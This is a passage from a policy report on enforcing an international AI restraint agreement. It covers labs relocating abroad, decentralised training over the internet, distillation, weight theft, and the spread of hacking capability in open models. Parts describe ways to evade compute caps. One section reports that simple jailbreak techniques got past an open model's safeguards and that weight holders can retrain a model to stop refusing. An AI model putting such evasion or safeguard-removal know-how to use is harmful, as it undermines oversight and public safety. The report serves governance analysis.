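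The miners moved easily because each machine works alone. It needs cheap electricity and a modest internet connection, and its owner can sell it or plug it in on another continent. Texas, a rich host, also wanted their business, and no foreign government tried to stop the state from hosting them. In Kazakhstan, however, the new mines strained the grid, and within months the authorities were cutting off their electricity, raising their taxes and closing illegal sites.

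A frontier AI developer would find it much harder to move than the miners did, because its chips have to work together. The United States, which took in more miners than any other country, would also be a signatory under most versions of a restraint agreement. The half of Chinese mining that survived is a more worrying comparison, because it shows how badly a government can enforce a ban against small, scattered machines. The same could happen with the small AI clusters that the MIRI draft covers.

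### OTRAG's rockets in Zaire and Libya

The West German company OTRAG tried to build cheap space rockets by bundling many identical tubes of fuel. Lutz Kayser founded it in 1975 with money from private investors who got generous tax breaks. West Germany was too crowded for launches, and a treaty limited its production of long-range missiles. So OTRAG leased about 100,000 square kilometres of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from President Mobutu Sese Seko. It launched its first test rocket there in 1977 and two more in 1978.

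The Soviet Union said that West Germany was developing missiles in Africa under cover of a private firm. Zaire's neighbours also objected, as did France, whose support Mobutu needed. In 1979 he told OTRAG to leave. The company moved to Libya, whose leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was much less open to Western pressure and wanted missiles of his own. The West German and American governments then objected, and within a few years OTRAG had left Libya too, though the Libyans kept some of its equipment. The company never reached orbit and closed later in the 1980s.

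OTRAG had everything a relocating firm needs except a host that could withstand pressure. Its rockets were conspicuous, and the possibility that it was building weapons alarmed foreign governments enough that they did not need proof. A frontier AI laboratory would be in a similar position. But pressure on Zaire, a fairly moderate host, drove the company to Libya, a more dangerous one, which then kept part of the technology. Signatories that forced an AI laboratory out of Malaysia would want to be sure it did not move to Russia with its model files.

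### Abdul Qadeer Khan's suppliers

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's centrifuges, also sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Most of his private suppliers never relocated. Swiss and German engineers, a South African workshop and Turkish electronics firms each provided part of what a customer needed, and a businessman in Dubai arranged much of the shipping. For Libya's order, the network had a Malaysian company make thousands of centrifuge parts. The company said it had not known what they were for, and Malaysian law did not properly control such exports at the time.

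The network traded for well over a decade. No country had to welcome it, since each saw only ordinary machine parts or nothing at all. Western intelligence services eventually infiltrated it. In October 2003, at American and British request, the German owner of a ship carrying Malaysian parts to Libya diverted it to Italy. Libya gave up its programme two months later. It had paid tens of millions of dollars but had never assembled a working enrichment plant. Courts in several countries later convicted some of the suppliers, but most served little time in prison.

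An AI version of the network could not order advanced processors from ordinary workshops, so it would have to steal or divert finished chips. But its customers would not have to assemble a trained model, whereas Libya received crates of parts and lacked the skill to put them together.

### Why a government might take the risk

A jurisdiction that hosts a relocating laboratory can tax it, sell it electricity and ask for early access to its models. It also gains an AI industry without having to train successive generations of researchers. Foreign tenants can also attract other business. ByteDance's subsidiary supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and according to Morales, that deal helped Nscale win contracts worth billions of dollars from Anthropic and Microsoft.

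The same example shows why most hosts would give in to American pressure. Once Nscale had American customers, it had far more to lose by offending Washington than by dropping ByteDance. The American rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American-owned buyers. Governments there know that one notorious tenant could stop their other data centres from getting new hardware. They would also risk sanctions for a company that might leave for a better offer.

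Under a restraint agreement, data centres may find it harder to attract other customers. If signatories capped training, their own developers might rent fewer chips, and the price of computing power could fall well below November's level. Data centres in places like Johor or Abu Dhabi would then have empty halls, and an outsider willing to pay the old price would be a more attractive customer. Signatories could avoid this by letting their firms keep renting chips abroad to serve their own customers, which both the MIRI draft and Plan A allow under supervision.

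A host country would also be in danger if the laboratory lost control of a superintelligence, so the most likely hosts are governments that think the warnings are exaggerated. These governments would probably supervise the laboratory least strictly.

### Pressure on the firms that stay

Even a laboratory that never reached the danger level could weaken an agreement by winning customers from firms that obeyed it. MIRI expects firms with lower safety costs to undercut their competitors in signatory countries, who would then lobby their governments not to join. It also expects careful firms to hesitate to accept limits while they compete with careless ones. A careless firm would keep any profits from its gamble, while the whole world would bear the loss if it failed.

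The summer of 2026 provided a small test. In June the US government had Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, and a month later Moonshot launched Kimi K3 (AsiaOne, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, 2026). Between the two events, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) cited a CNBC report that such restrictions might help Chinese companies. Axios reported that American companies were already turning to Chinese open models because they were cheaper, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

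The withdrawal cannot have contributed much to Kimi K3, which must have been in development for months. But it made the complaint about one-sided limits easy to believe. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported the day before the launch that Anthropic had publicly responded by asking for tighter export controls on its Chinese rivals. Competition from outside can therefore push firms to demand looser rules for themselves or stricter ones for their rivals. Only the first demand weakens an agreement, and firms are more likely to make it if they think the signatories have no power over the competitor.

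Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was $300 million in June, a small fraction of what Anthropic spends on computing power in a single quarter, so its own sales do not yet explain the alarm. But those sales understate the competitive pressure, because other companies can run an open model and charge for it while paying Moonshot little or nothing. An unrestrained firm that gives its models away could therefore take a good deal of business from signatories' firms while earning little itself.

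Firms can also use the threat of moving to win concessions without actually moving. A laboratory that told its government it would move to the Gulf unless the cap was raised might get its way, even if the Gulf lacked the chips it needed. Officials could more easily refuse if they had already checked how many chips each likely host could offer and whether the supplier could cut that host off.

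## Assess open groups that train models over the internet

Members of an open collective can train one model together over the internet without moving their chips, whereas a laboratory that moves abroad has to find a country that will take its chips. With enough members, the hardware would be in thousands of homes and small data centres, and no single government could close it all down. The largest known run of this kind used about a thousandth of the computing power that went into xAI's Grok 4.

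### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, thousands of chips split each batch of data and must combine their updates to the model before starting the next. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Data centres have special cabling for this. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate servers exchange tens.

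A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at this speed, exchanging one full update of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 8 days. The model's training took about 235,000 updates, so the run would last some 5,000 years.

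Volunteers also come and go. In a standard training run, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one missing machine stops them all. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, but it had spare chips and could restart from a saved copy of the model. A run whose volunteers left every few minutes would make little progress between restarts.

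### How to train over slow links

The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each participant trains a full copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps before everyone averages the changes. This cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500 with a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight is about equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. Epoch AI extends that trend to 10,000 participants and estimates a sixfold loss of effective computing power, though nobody has tested anything near that number.

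Participants can also send smaller updates by rounding each number to fewer bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. The start-up Covenant AI did both when it trained Covenant-72B. Participants divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only 64 from each block, using 2 bits for a number's value and 12 for its position (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). That makes 896 bits a block instead of 131,072, or 146 times less. They also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times less than with a full exchange at every step. Rounding and dropping numbers makes each update less accurate, but sending the unsent part later recovers much of the loss.

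Both methods require each participant to have enough memory for the whole model. Another method splits the model's layers among machines, which pass intermediate results along a chain. A gaming card can then help train a model far too large to fit in its memory. This method suits wide models best, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that machines pass along but quadruples the calculations between exchanges. The start-up Pluralis Research also compresses the data about a hundredfold. But the chain moves only as fast as its slowest stage. In the company's latest run, the pooled chips processed 63 percent as much text per unit of rated speed as an H100 cluster training a similar model.

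Reinforcement learning, now an important part of post-training, is easier to spread out. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and a central group of machines uses the scores to update the model. The machines that generate attempts need a recent copy of the model but don't have to exchange updates with one another. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way for INTELLECT-2, and generating attempts took four times as much computing power as training on them. Some of that work is wasted because the attempts come from a slightly outdated model and many don't improve the model.

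*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause may have nothing to do with decentralisation. Prime Intellect trained the model's successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster. Reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model, so a collective must either train one or use one that a laboratory has released.

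Epoch AI doubts that slow connections will limit these runs any time soon. It estimates that smaller updates would have allowed INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model trained with 6 × 10²² FLOP, to use 64 times as much computing power. Sending those updates while the chips kept working would have allowed another factor of four. Together, these changes would have allowed a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3 percent of Grok 4's total. Larger runs depend on methods that nobody has yet combined at scale.

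### What the runs have produced

The table uses the common rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word fragment that the model reads). The exception is Pluralis, which measured its own total. Marin's model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the calculation includes only those.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware at any one time | Grok 4 used |
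|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s | 8,000 times more |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | About 20 groups of eight B200s | 1,000 times more |
| Pluralis-8B, June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | About 100 cards, mostly consumer models | 16,000 times more |
| Orion-100B, 2026, stopped early | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s | 750,000 times more |
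| Marin, due December 2026, not pooled | 535 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Donated chips | 200 times more |

INTELLECT-1 was much weaker than expected for its size. It scored 32.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a slightly smaller model trained centrally on twice as much text, scored 41.7 percent.

Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then needed only 70 seconds to exchange updates, against about 8 minutes for INTELLECT-1. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly ahead of two centrally trained models of similar size, Llama 2 70B and K2. It trailed both on two common-sense tests, but both had trained on more text. After extra training for conversation, it solved 64 percent of school mathematics problems in one test, compared with K2's 79 percent. Slow links therefore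 seem to have done little to reduce its performance compared with central runs of similar size. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a standard model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) says that anonymous people on home internet connections trained Covenant-72B. Their connections may have been ordinary, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s. That equals roughly 18 H100s, so each participant would have exceeded the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. On average, only 17 participants contributed to each update.

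Pluralis-8B is better evidence of what ordinary hardware can do. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes took part, most of them with gaming or workstation cards, though Pluralis admitted only about 60 at a time. The model learned almost as well as one that Pluralis trained centrally, but both runs used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't show how much the compression reduced quality. An earlier Pluralis run used more than 1,700 consumer cards to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model.

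Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 700 times less computing power. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports that his company, Macrocosmos, rented single chips in five American data centres and stopped after about two days because of the cost. The system processed 9,000 tokens a second. At that rate, processing Covenant-72B's training text would have taken almost four years. Cruz argues that old, scattered chips could make this kind of training cheaper than a data centre. One complete copy of his model ran on hardware costing $20 an hour, compared with about $50 for a Covenant participant. But the cheaper hardware is so much slower that, at the chips' rated speeds, each operation costs about 45 percent more.

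Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for useful computing. After Covenant AI left in April 2026, the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves promised a model with a trillion parameters, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*. That summer the same part of the network produced Teutonic-I, which has 10 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes a 70-day contest in which people worked separately to improve the current best model, and any version that did better replaced it. Entrants don't need to exchange updates, but each must be able to train the whole model alone.

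### Epoch AI's forecast with a frozen frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs but had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in five years (4⁵ = 1,024), at the end of 2030, rather than in the five and a half years Epoch AI gives. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can find enough chips to keep growing at this rate, so it expects them not to reach the frontier this decade.

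If signatories froze the frontier, a 1,000-fold gap would close in 2.3 years at twentyfold annual growth (20^2.3 ≈ 1,000). Counted from the date of the forecast, that is the spring of 2028. If they stopped later, after a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, the gap would be about 20,000-fold and take 3.3 years to close.

| Yearly growth of decentralised runs | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap if the frontier grows fivefold a year | Years if the frontier is frozen |
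|---|---|---|
| 20× | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 14× | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| 10× | 10 | 3.0 |
| 5× | Never | 4.3 |
| 2× | Never | 10 |

The twentyfold annual rate may be slightly high. Epoch AI derives it from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, which over five full years would be about fourteenfold a year. If the frontier were frozen, the lower rate would delay catching up by only a few months.

These dates are for equal computing power. A collective that lost five-sixths of its computing power to poor coordination, as in Epoch AI's extrapolation to 10,000 participants, would need another seven months to make up the loss if its computing power grew twentyfold a year.

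### Can the growth last?

Growth in the size of open groups' training runs seems to have paused in 2026. Covenant-72B was already in training when Epoch AI made its forecast, and no completed run twenty times larger, or about 10²⁵ FLOP, is publicly known. One slow year is weak evidence when there are so few runs, but early growth was also easier, because a collective can go from a dozen participants to twenty by recruiting a few enthusiasts. A run a thousand times the size of Covenant-72B would need about 160,000 B200s to finish in the same time.

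Epoch AI uses earlier projects to estimate an upper limit on the computing power open groups could gather. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak in 2020, when people joined to help study the coronavirus, it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 and a twenty-fifth of the amount used to train Grok 4.

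That figure is too high in one way, because Folding@home gives each machine a separate job, whereas machines training a model have to keep exchanging results. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying its speed directly to AI. The figure is also out of date, because graphics cards have become much faster. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak. The cards that trained Pluralis-8B each managed about 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 280,000 like them could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. This is still less than half of Grok 4's total, and it assumes that as many volunteers would own expensive cards and that the cards could work together as efficiently as a hundred machines did.

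The Bitcoin network gives a much higher ceiling, because it shows how much capital a network without an owner can attract when it pays well. Epoch AI values the network's mining equipment and infrastructure at about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the example run. Bitcoin machines can't do the training because they are built for a single calculation.

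Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that they could keep growing fast for three to six years. Those figures are inconsistent, because runs growing twentyfold a year would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. A collective that depended on volunteers, as Folding@home does, would therefore stop well short of a frozen frontier, but one that could raise money on Bitcoin's scale could pass it.

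Bitcoin miners earn coins that they can sell immediately, but a group that trains a model and gives it away earns nothing from it. Its contributors must work for free or accept a token whose price depends on what buyers hope it will be worth. Pluralis wants to train models whose complete parameters no participant ever holds, so that the network can charge for access and share the income. If that worked, it would remove much of the financial obstacle, but the model would not be open.

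Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture capital in the leading decentralised AI start-ups by mid-2025, enough to cover about 7 percent of the $2.1 billion rent for a 10²⁷ FLOP run. The hardware for Covenant-72B cost roughly $2 million, at $50 an hour for each participant over the 80 or so days of work that its batch sizes imply.

Large sums would also tend to make a network easier to find. Much Bitcoin mining takes place in warehouses full of machines because buying power and equipment in bulk saves money, and an AI network would have the same incentive. To keep each member within the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s, a collective would need about 18,000 members for the example run, even if it worked as efficiently as a data centre. If it were six times less efficient, it would need more than 100,000. Chip purchases on this scale would be hard to miss, although Epoch AI is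 right that rules enforced only at large data centres cannot reach every decentralised run.

### Who pays and who decides

Marin, the group in the table that comes closest to the frontier, does not pool hardware. It began at Stanford and publishes its code, data and experiments as it goes. Its chips are a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori, and its full-time engineers work for a nonprofit, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). At that size, the run would exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. But a government that wanted to stop it would know whom to contact, and the donor could withdraw the chips.

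Companies run most of the pooled projects too. Prime Intellect chose who could join INTELLECT-1. Anyone with suitable hardware could apply to join Pluralis-8B, but the company's server checked each machine, decided which part of the model it would work on, and issued a credential that expired unless the server renewed it. Pluralis ran the first and last stages of the model itself and had machines in every other stage, so the company held the complete model for this run, though its contributors did not. If a court had ordered Pluralis to switch off its machines, the run would have stopped.

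The Covenant-72B run was more open because participants didn't need permission to join. But they exchanged updates through storage from Cloudflare, an American company, and a validator scored each contribution and chose which to use. Templar's *checkpoint one*, an account of the run by Covenant AI's own project, adds that the validator with the largest stake, or the most trusted one, keeps the saved copies of the model that latecomers need. A group could replace each of these services only if someone had prepared a substitute.

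The dispute that followed shows how unclear control can be. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said he was leaving because Steeves still ran Bittensor, although Bittensor claimed that nobody did. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his allegation that Steeves had cut off payments to Covenant's projects. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, Steeves says he has no power to do that. TAO lost 15 percent of its value within two hours of Dare's announcement, which reduced the value of every participant's pay. But according to BlockEden.xyz, participants restarted all three of Covenant's projects from public code after the company left.

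The venture-funded networks are therefore more like companies with unusual suppliers than collectives. They have investors, staff and bank accounts, so a signatory can regulate them much as it would any other firm. If they move abroad, they face the same problems as other relocating firms, except that their contributors may still live in signatory countries. The restarted Bittensor projects are closer to a real collective, and so would be a volunteer group that used public code and had no company behind it. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for that.

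### Could governments prosecute the members?

A fully decentralised run might have no obvious person to hold responsible. Each member would supply a small amount of computing that is legal by itself, so signatories would first have to make it an offence to knowingly contribute to a run above the cap. They would then have to find the members, some of whom would live in countries outside the agreement.

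The nearest precedent is probably Tornado Cash, software on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of its developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison. The following year an American jury convicted another, Roman Storm, on one of three charges. The software kept working throughout because no one had to maintain it.

A training run is easier to disrupt, because it needs chips, electricity and fresh contributions for months. Its organisers also have to advertise for members, and investigators can join. Pluralis could count would-be contributors by their internet addresses. Members could disguise their addresses, but routing large updates through other countries would slow the exchange. Governments probably wouldn't need to catch everyone. Arresting a few organisers and large contributors might scare off enough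 of the others to make a frontier-sized run impossible, though a small run could survive.

An agreement could also give people more reason to join a training collective. At present, most people who want an open model can download a better one than any collective has trained. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter more if companies stop releasing such models, which a restraint agreement might require. Some demand for places is already unmet, since the company behind Pluralis-8B admitted 208 of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join. A collective would need hundreds of thousands of graphics cards to match Folding@home.

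## Allow for released, copied and stolen models

The chip counts so far have assumed that an outsider trains a model from scratch, but few would need to. An outsider can skip that work by downloading a released model, and it can also distil a signatory's model or steal the model files. The best downloadable models took far more computing power to train than any open collective has gathered. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. That is about twelve times the total for Covenant-72B.

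### Downloading a model and training it further

How much a downloaded model saves depends on who downloads it. Sixteen H100s, the most the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would need about 29 years to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5. Ten thousand would need 17 days, and renting them at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $12 million. The saved computing is therefore a small part of what a state gains from the download. The state also avoids the failed experiments, the spending on data and the years needed to build an experienced team.

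Further training can improve a released model a good deal. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro in October by giving Kimi K3, launched three months earlier, much more post-training on tasks from hundreds of fields, according to the launch post on Kimi's website. The new model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai similarly built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier.

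But Moonshot and Z.ai were improving their own models. They had the original training data, the practice tasks, the software that scores attempts and the engineers who built it all, none of which comes with the weights. Closed laboratories also learn from customers who use their coding agents at work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls this the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories can dominate. The outsider also needs chips to run the downloaded model. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone fill the memory of 35 H100s.

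### How far released models trail

| Measure | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks, in an analysis of 17 tests | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks, in the same analysis | 8–10 months |
| Barry's cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo on 3 December 2026 | 6 months |

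The largest difference is between public and private tests. Developers can see the questions in a public test, so they can train their models on similar ones or accidentally include some in the training data. Chinese laboratories have an extra reason to aim for high scores, because they need to look close to the frontier to attract users and investors. Private tests avoid most of this, but they may exaggerate the gap between Chinese models and the frontier. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a badly configured server lowers the score.

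The choice of index also matters. Raschka's figures come from the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. On another Artificial Analysis score, reported in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro got 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that such averages can hide a serious weakness in a particular skill, and that leading American laboratories have a better sense of which skills matter.

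The lag of open models has no clear trend. Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025 and four in 2026. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. In February, Lambert expected the best open models to stay six to nine months behind.

Private tests are probably the better guide to research ability, since nobody can prepare for a research project by memorising the answers. But overestimating the lag would be a worse mistake for signatories than underestimating it. The lag already assumed for China, about six months, or three in the bad case, also suits released models, because most of the leading ones are Chinese.

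### Why companies release the best open models

Volunteers can't afford to train models like these. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, comes from one of the richest companies in the world. Z.ai has been at work since 2019, and its founders' group at Tsinghua University released the first GLM model in March 2021. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives this experience as the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results. Chinese laboratories also build openly on one another's methods, so each can run fewer experiments.

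If China joined, the two governments could stop most new releases near the frontier by dealing with perhaps ten companies. Beijing may be less committed to open release than Chinese laboratories are. In October it proposed export controls that would ban some AI hacking technology and restrict tools that find software flaws automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The laboratories could also run short of money. Interconnects expected China's open laboratories to face funding trouble as early as late 2026, with the effects on their models showing three to nine months later.

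The same essay argues that a ban on open models can't work, because some other country would train one near the frontier and publish it. Renting the chips to repeat Kimi K2.5's training would cost $12 million, which supports the argument for models of that level. The argument is less convincing for models as capable as today's best closed ones, because a country outside the agreement would also need the experiments and the staff, and couldn't start from anyone's newest weights.

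### Distilling a signatory's model

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains a student model on the answers. The student avoids much of the trial and error that the stronger model needed. DeepSeek measured the benefit in early 2025 using a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. A copy trained with long reinforcement learning solved 47 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, while a copy trained instead on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model solved 73 percent.

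Distillation can take very little computing power. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), trained another 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on just 1,000 worked answers from Google's Gemini. Its score on the same competition rose from 27 to 57 percent, partly because they also made it think for longer. The training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Alibaba had used roughly 350,000 times as much to pre-train the model. Distillation takes this little computing power only for someone who already has a good base model, so an outsider would normally download one first.

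Laboratories appear to do this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens, the collection would contain 80 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the text for Marin's current run. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, it would cost $1.6 million. Anthropic is hardly a neutral source, since it competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, but the small amounts of money and text involved show why a laboratory would be tempted.

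Nobody has measured how much computing power distillation saves at the frontier, but Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough upper bound. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the capabilities index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eleven times as much as Kimi K2.5, though Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Algorithmic progress of threefold to tenfold a year would explain a factor of two or three in that time. That leaves a factor of about four to seven for distillation, methods copied in other ways, practice on the tests, and error in the estimates. If distillation accounted for all of it, the example run would need between 40,000 and 75,000 H100s instead of 290,000, provided a model of that level already existed to learn from.

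*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) showed that early models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but improved little on tasks those answers did not cover. Lambert thinks much of the open models' catching up has come from distillation, but that it matters less now that developers rely on reinforcement learning. He doubts that stricter rules on distillation would decide who leads. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which one source blamed partly on better defences, is some evidence against his view.

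### Stealing the files

A thief gets the signatory's model with no lag, and may get one that the laboratory never released. Stealing a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would save the thief the entire example run and the experiments that led up to it. The thief would still need a data centre to run many copies. They could give the model more post-training but might struggle to build its successor, because the files contain no record of the training data or methods.

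The best-known losses so far were leaks by people with legitimate access. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an early version of a Mistral model. Neither was the best model at the time. Spies have also targeted the hardware used to train and run models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

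RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to attack a laboratory and defines five levels of security. At the top level, a laboratory could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged that level out of reach at the time. Laboratories have improved their security since then. In 2025, for example, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A model the size of Kimi K3, about 2.8 terabytes, could be copied over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection in under 40 minutes. At one megabyte a second, copying it would take 32 days, which would give the laboratory more time to detect the theft.

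Laboratories say little about attempted break-ins, so the risk is hard to estimate. It would be unwise to assume that a major intelligence service could not steal a particular model if it made that a priority for several years. A restraint agreement would give it those years, because the most valuable model would stay the same. The agreement would also give laboratories time to improve their security, and they could keep their most dangerous models off any network.

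### Which danger level released models have reached

The hacking skills that put released models at or near the danger level for cyberattacks spread within months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits by itself. Less than five months later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of tests but failed against Claude. Stronger safeguards would have slowed misuse, but someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and no provider can cut off their access.

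Epoch AI's October test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox suggests that the model has a real but uneven ability to turn published security fixes into attacks. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed. The attacks were cheap, but *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the total cost of the research above $100,000. None of the companies through which the researchers ran the model, including Z.ai, stopped them.

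In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert argues that the danger is smaller than many people feared. He thinks that if Mythos had leaked in April, attacks would have increased sooner but the kind of threat would not have changed. An exploit is only one step in an attack, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. However, he was writing during a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and admitted he was nervous about his conclusion. An agreement meant to prevent catastrophe could survive this kind of damage, but how fast the capability spread is a bad sign for any later one that would do more harm.

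Developers that release weights can still delay them or train out some dangerous skills. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks and let selected security partners test the model first. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed cyberattack material from both the training text and the practice tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 81 percent on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the filtering and 33 percent for Kimi K3. The filtering thus removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and most of the rest presumably came from better general programming ability.

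Filtering may work better where a skill depends on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of small models, and the models then resisted a modest amount of retraining on that subject. They did not test the method against anything like a state laboratory.

No released model has automated AI research, and neither has any closed model with public test results. If a model could do this, Moonshot's experience suggests the ability would be very hard for its developer to remove. Automated research relies on programming, reasoning and carrying out long projects, which are the skills customers pay for.

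### What would remain after a freeze

Governments can't recall a released model, because thousands of people may have copies. Every outsider could start with at least whatever was public on the day of signing. If governments had signed on 3 December 2026, that would have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index that Raschka uses, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

The real minimum is higher than the released model's score, because outsiders can train the model further. The score on Moonshot's hacking test rose from 33 to 90.5 percent in three months without a new base model, so judging Kimi K3 by its July score would have badly underestimated what those weights could become. Sixteen H100s could reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in six months, and 10,000 could reach it in seven hours. Signatories would therefore have to test what a public model can do after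 determined retraining and set their danger level accordingly. They would also have to stop new releases while they negotiated, or companies might publish their best work just before the deadline.

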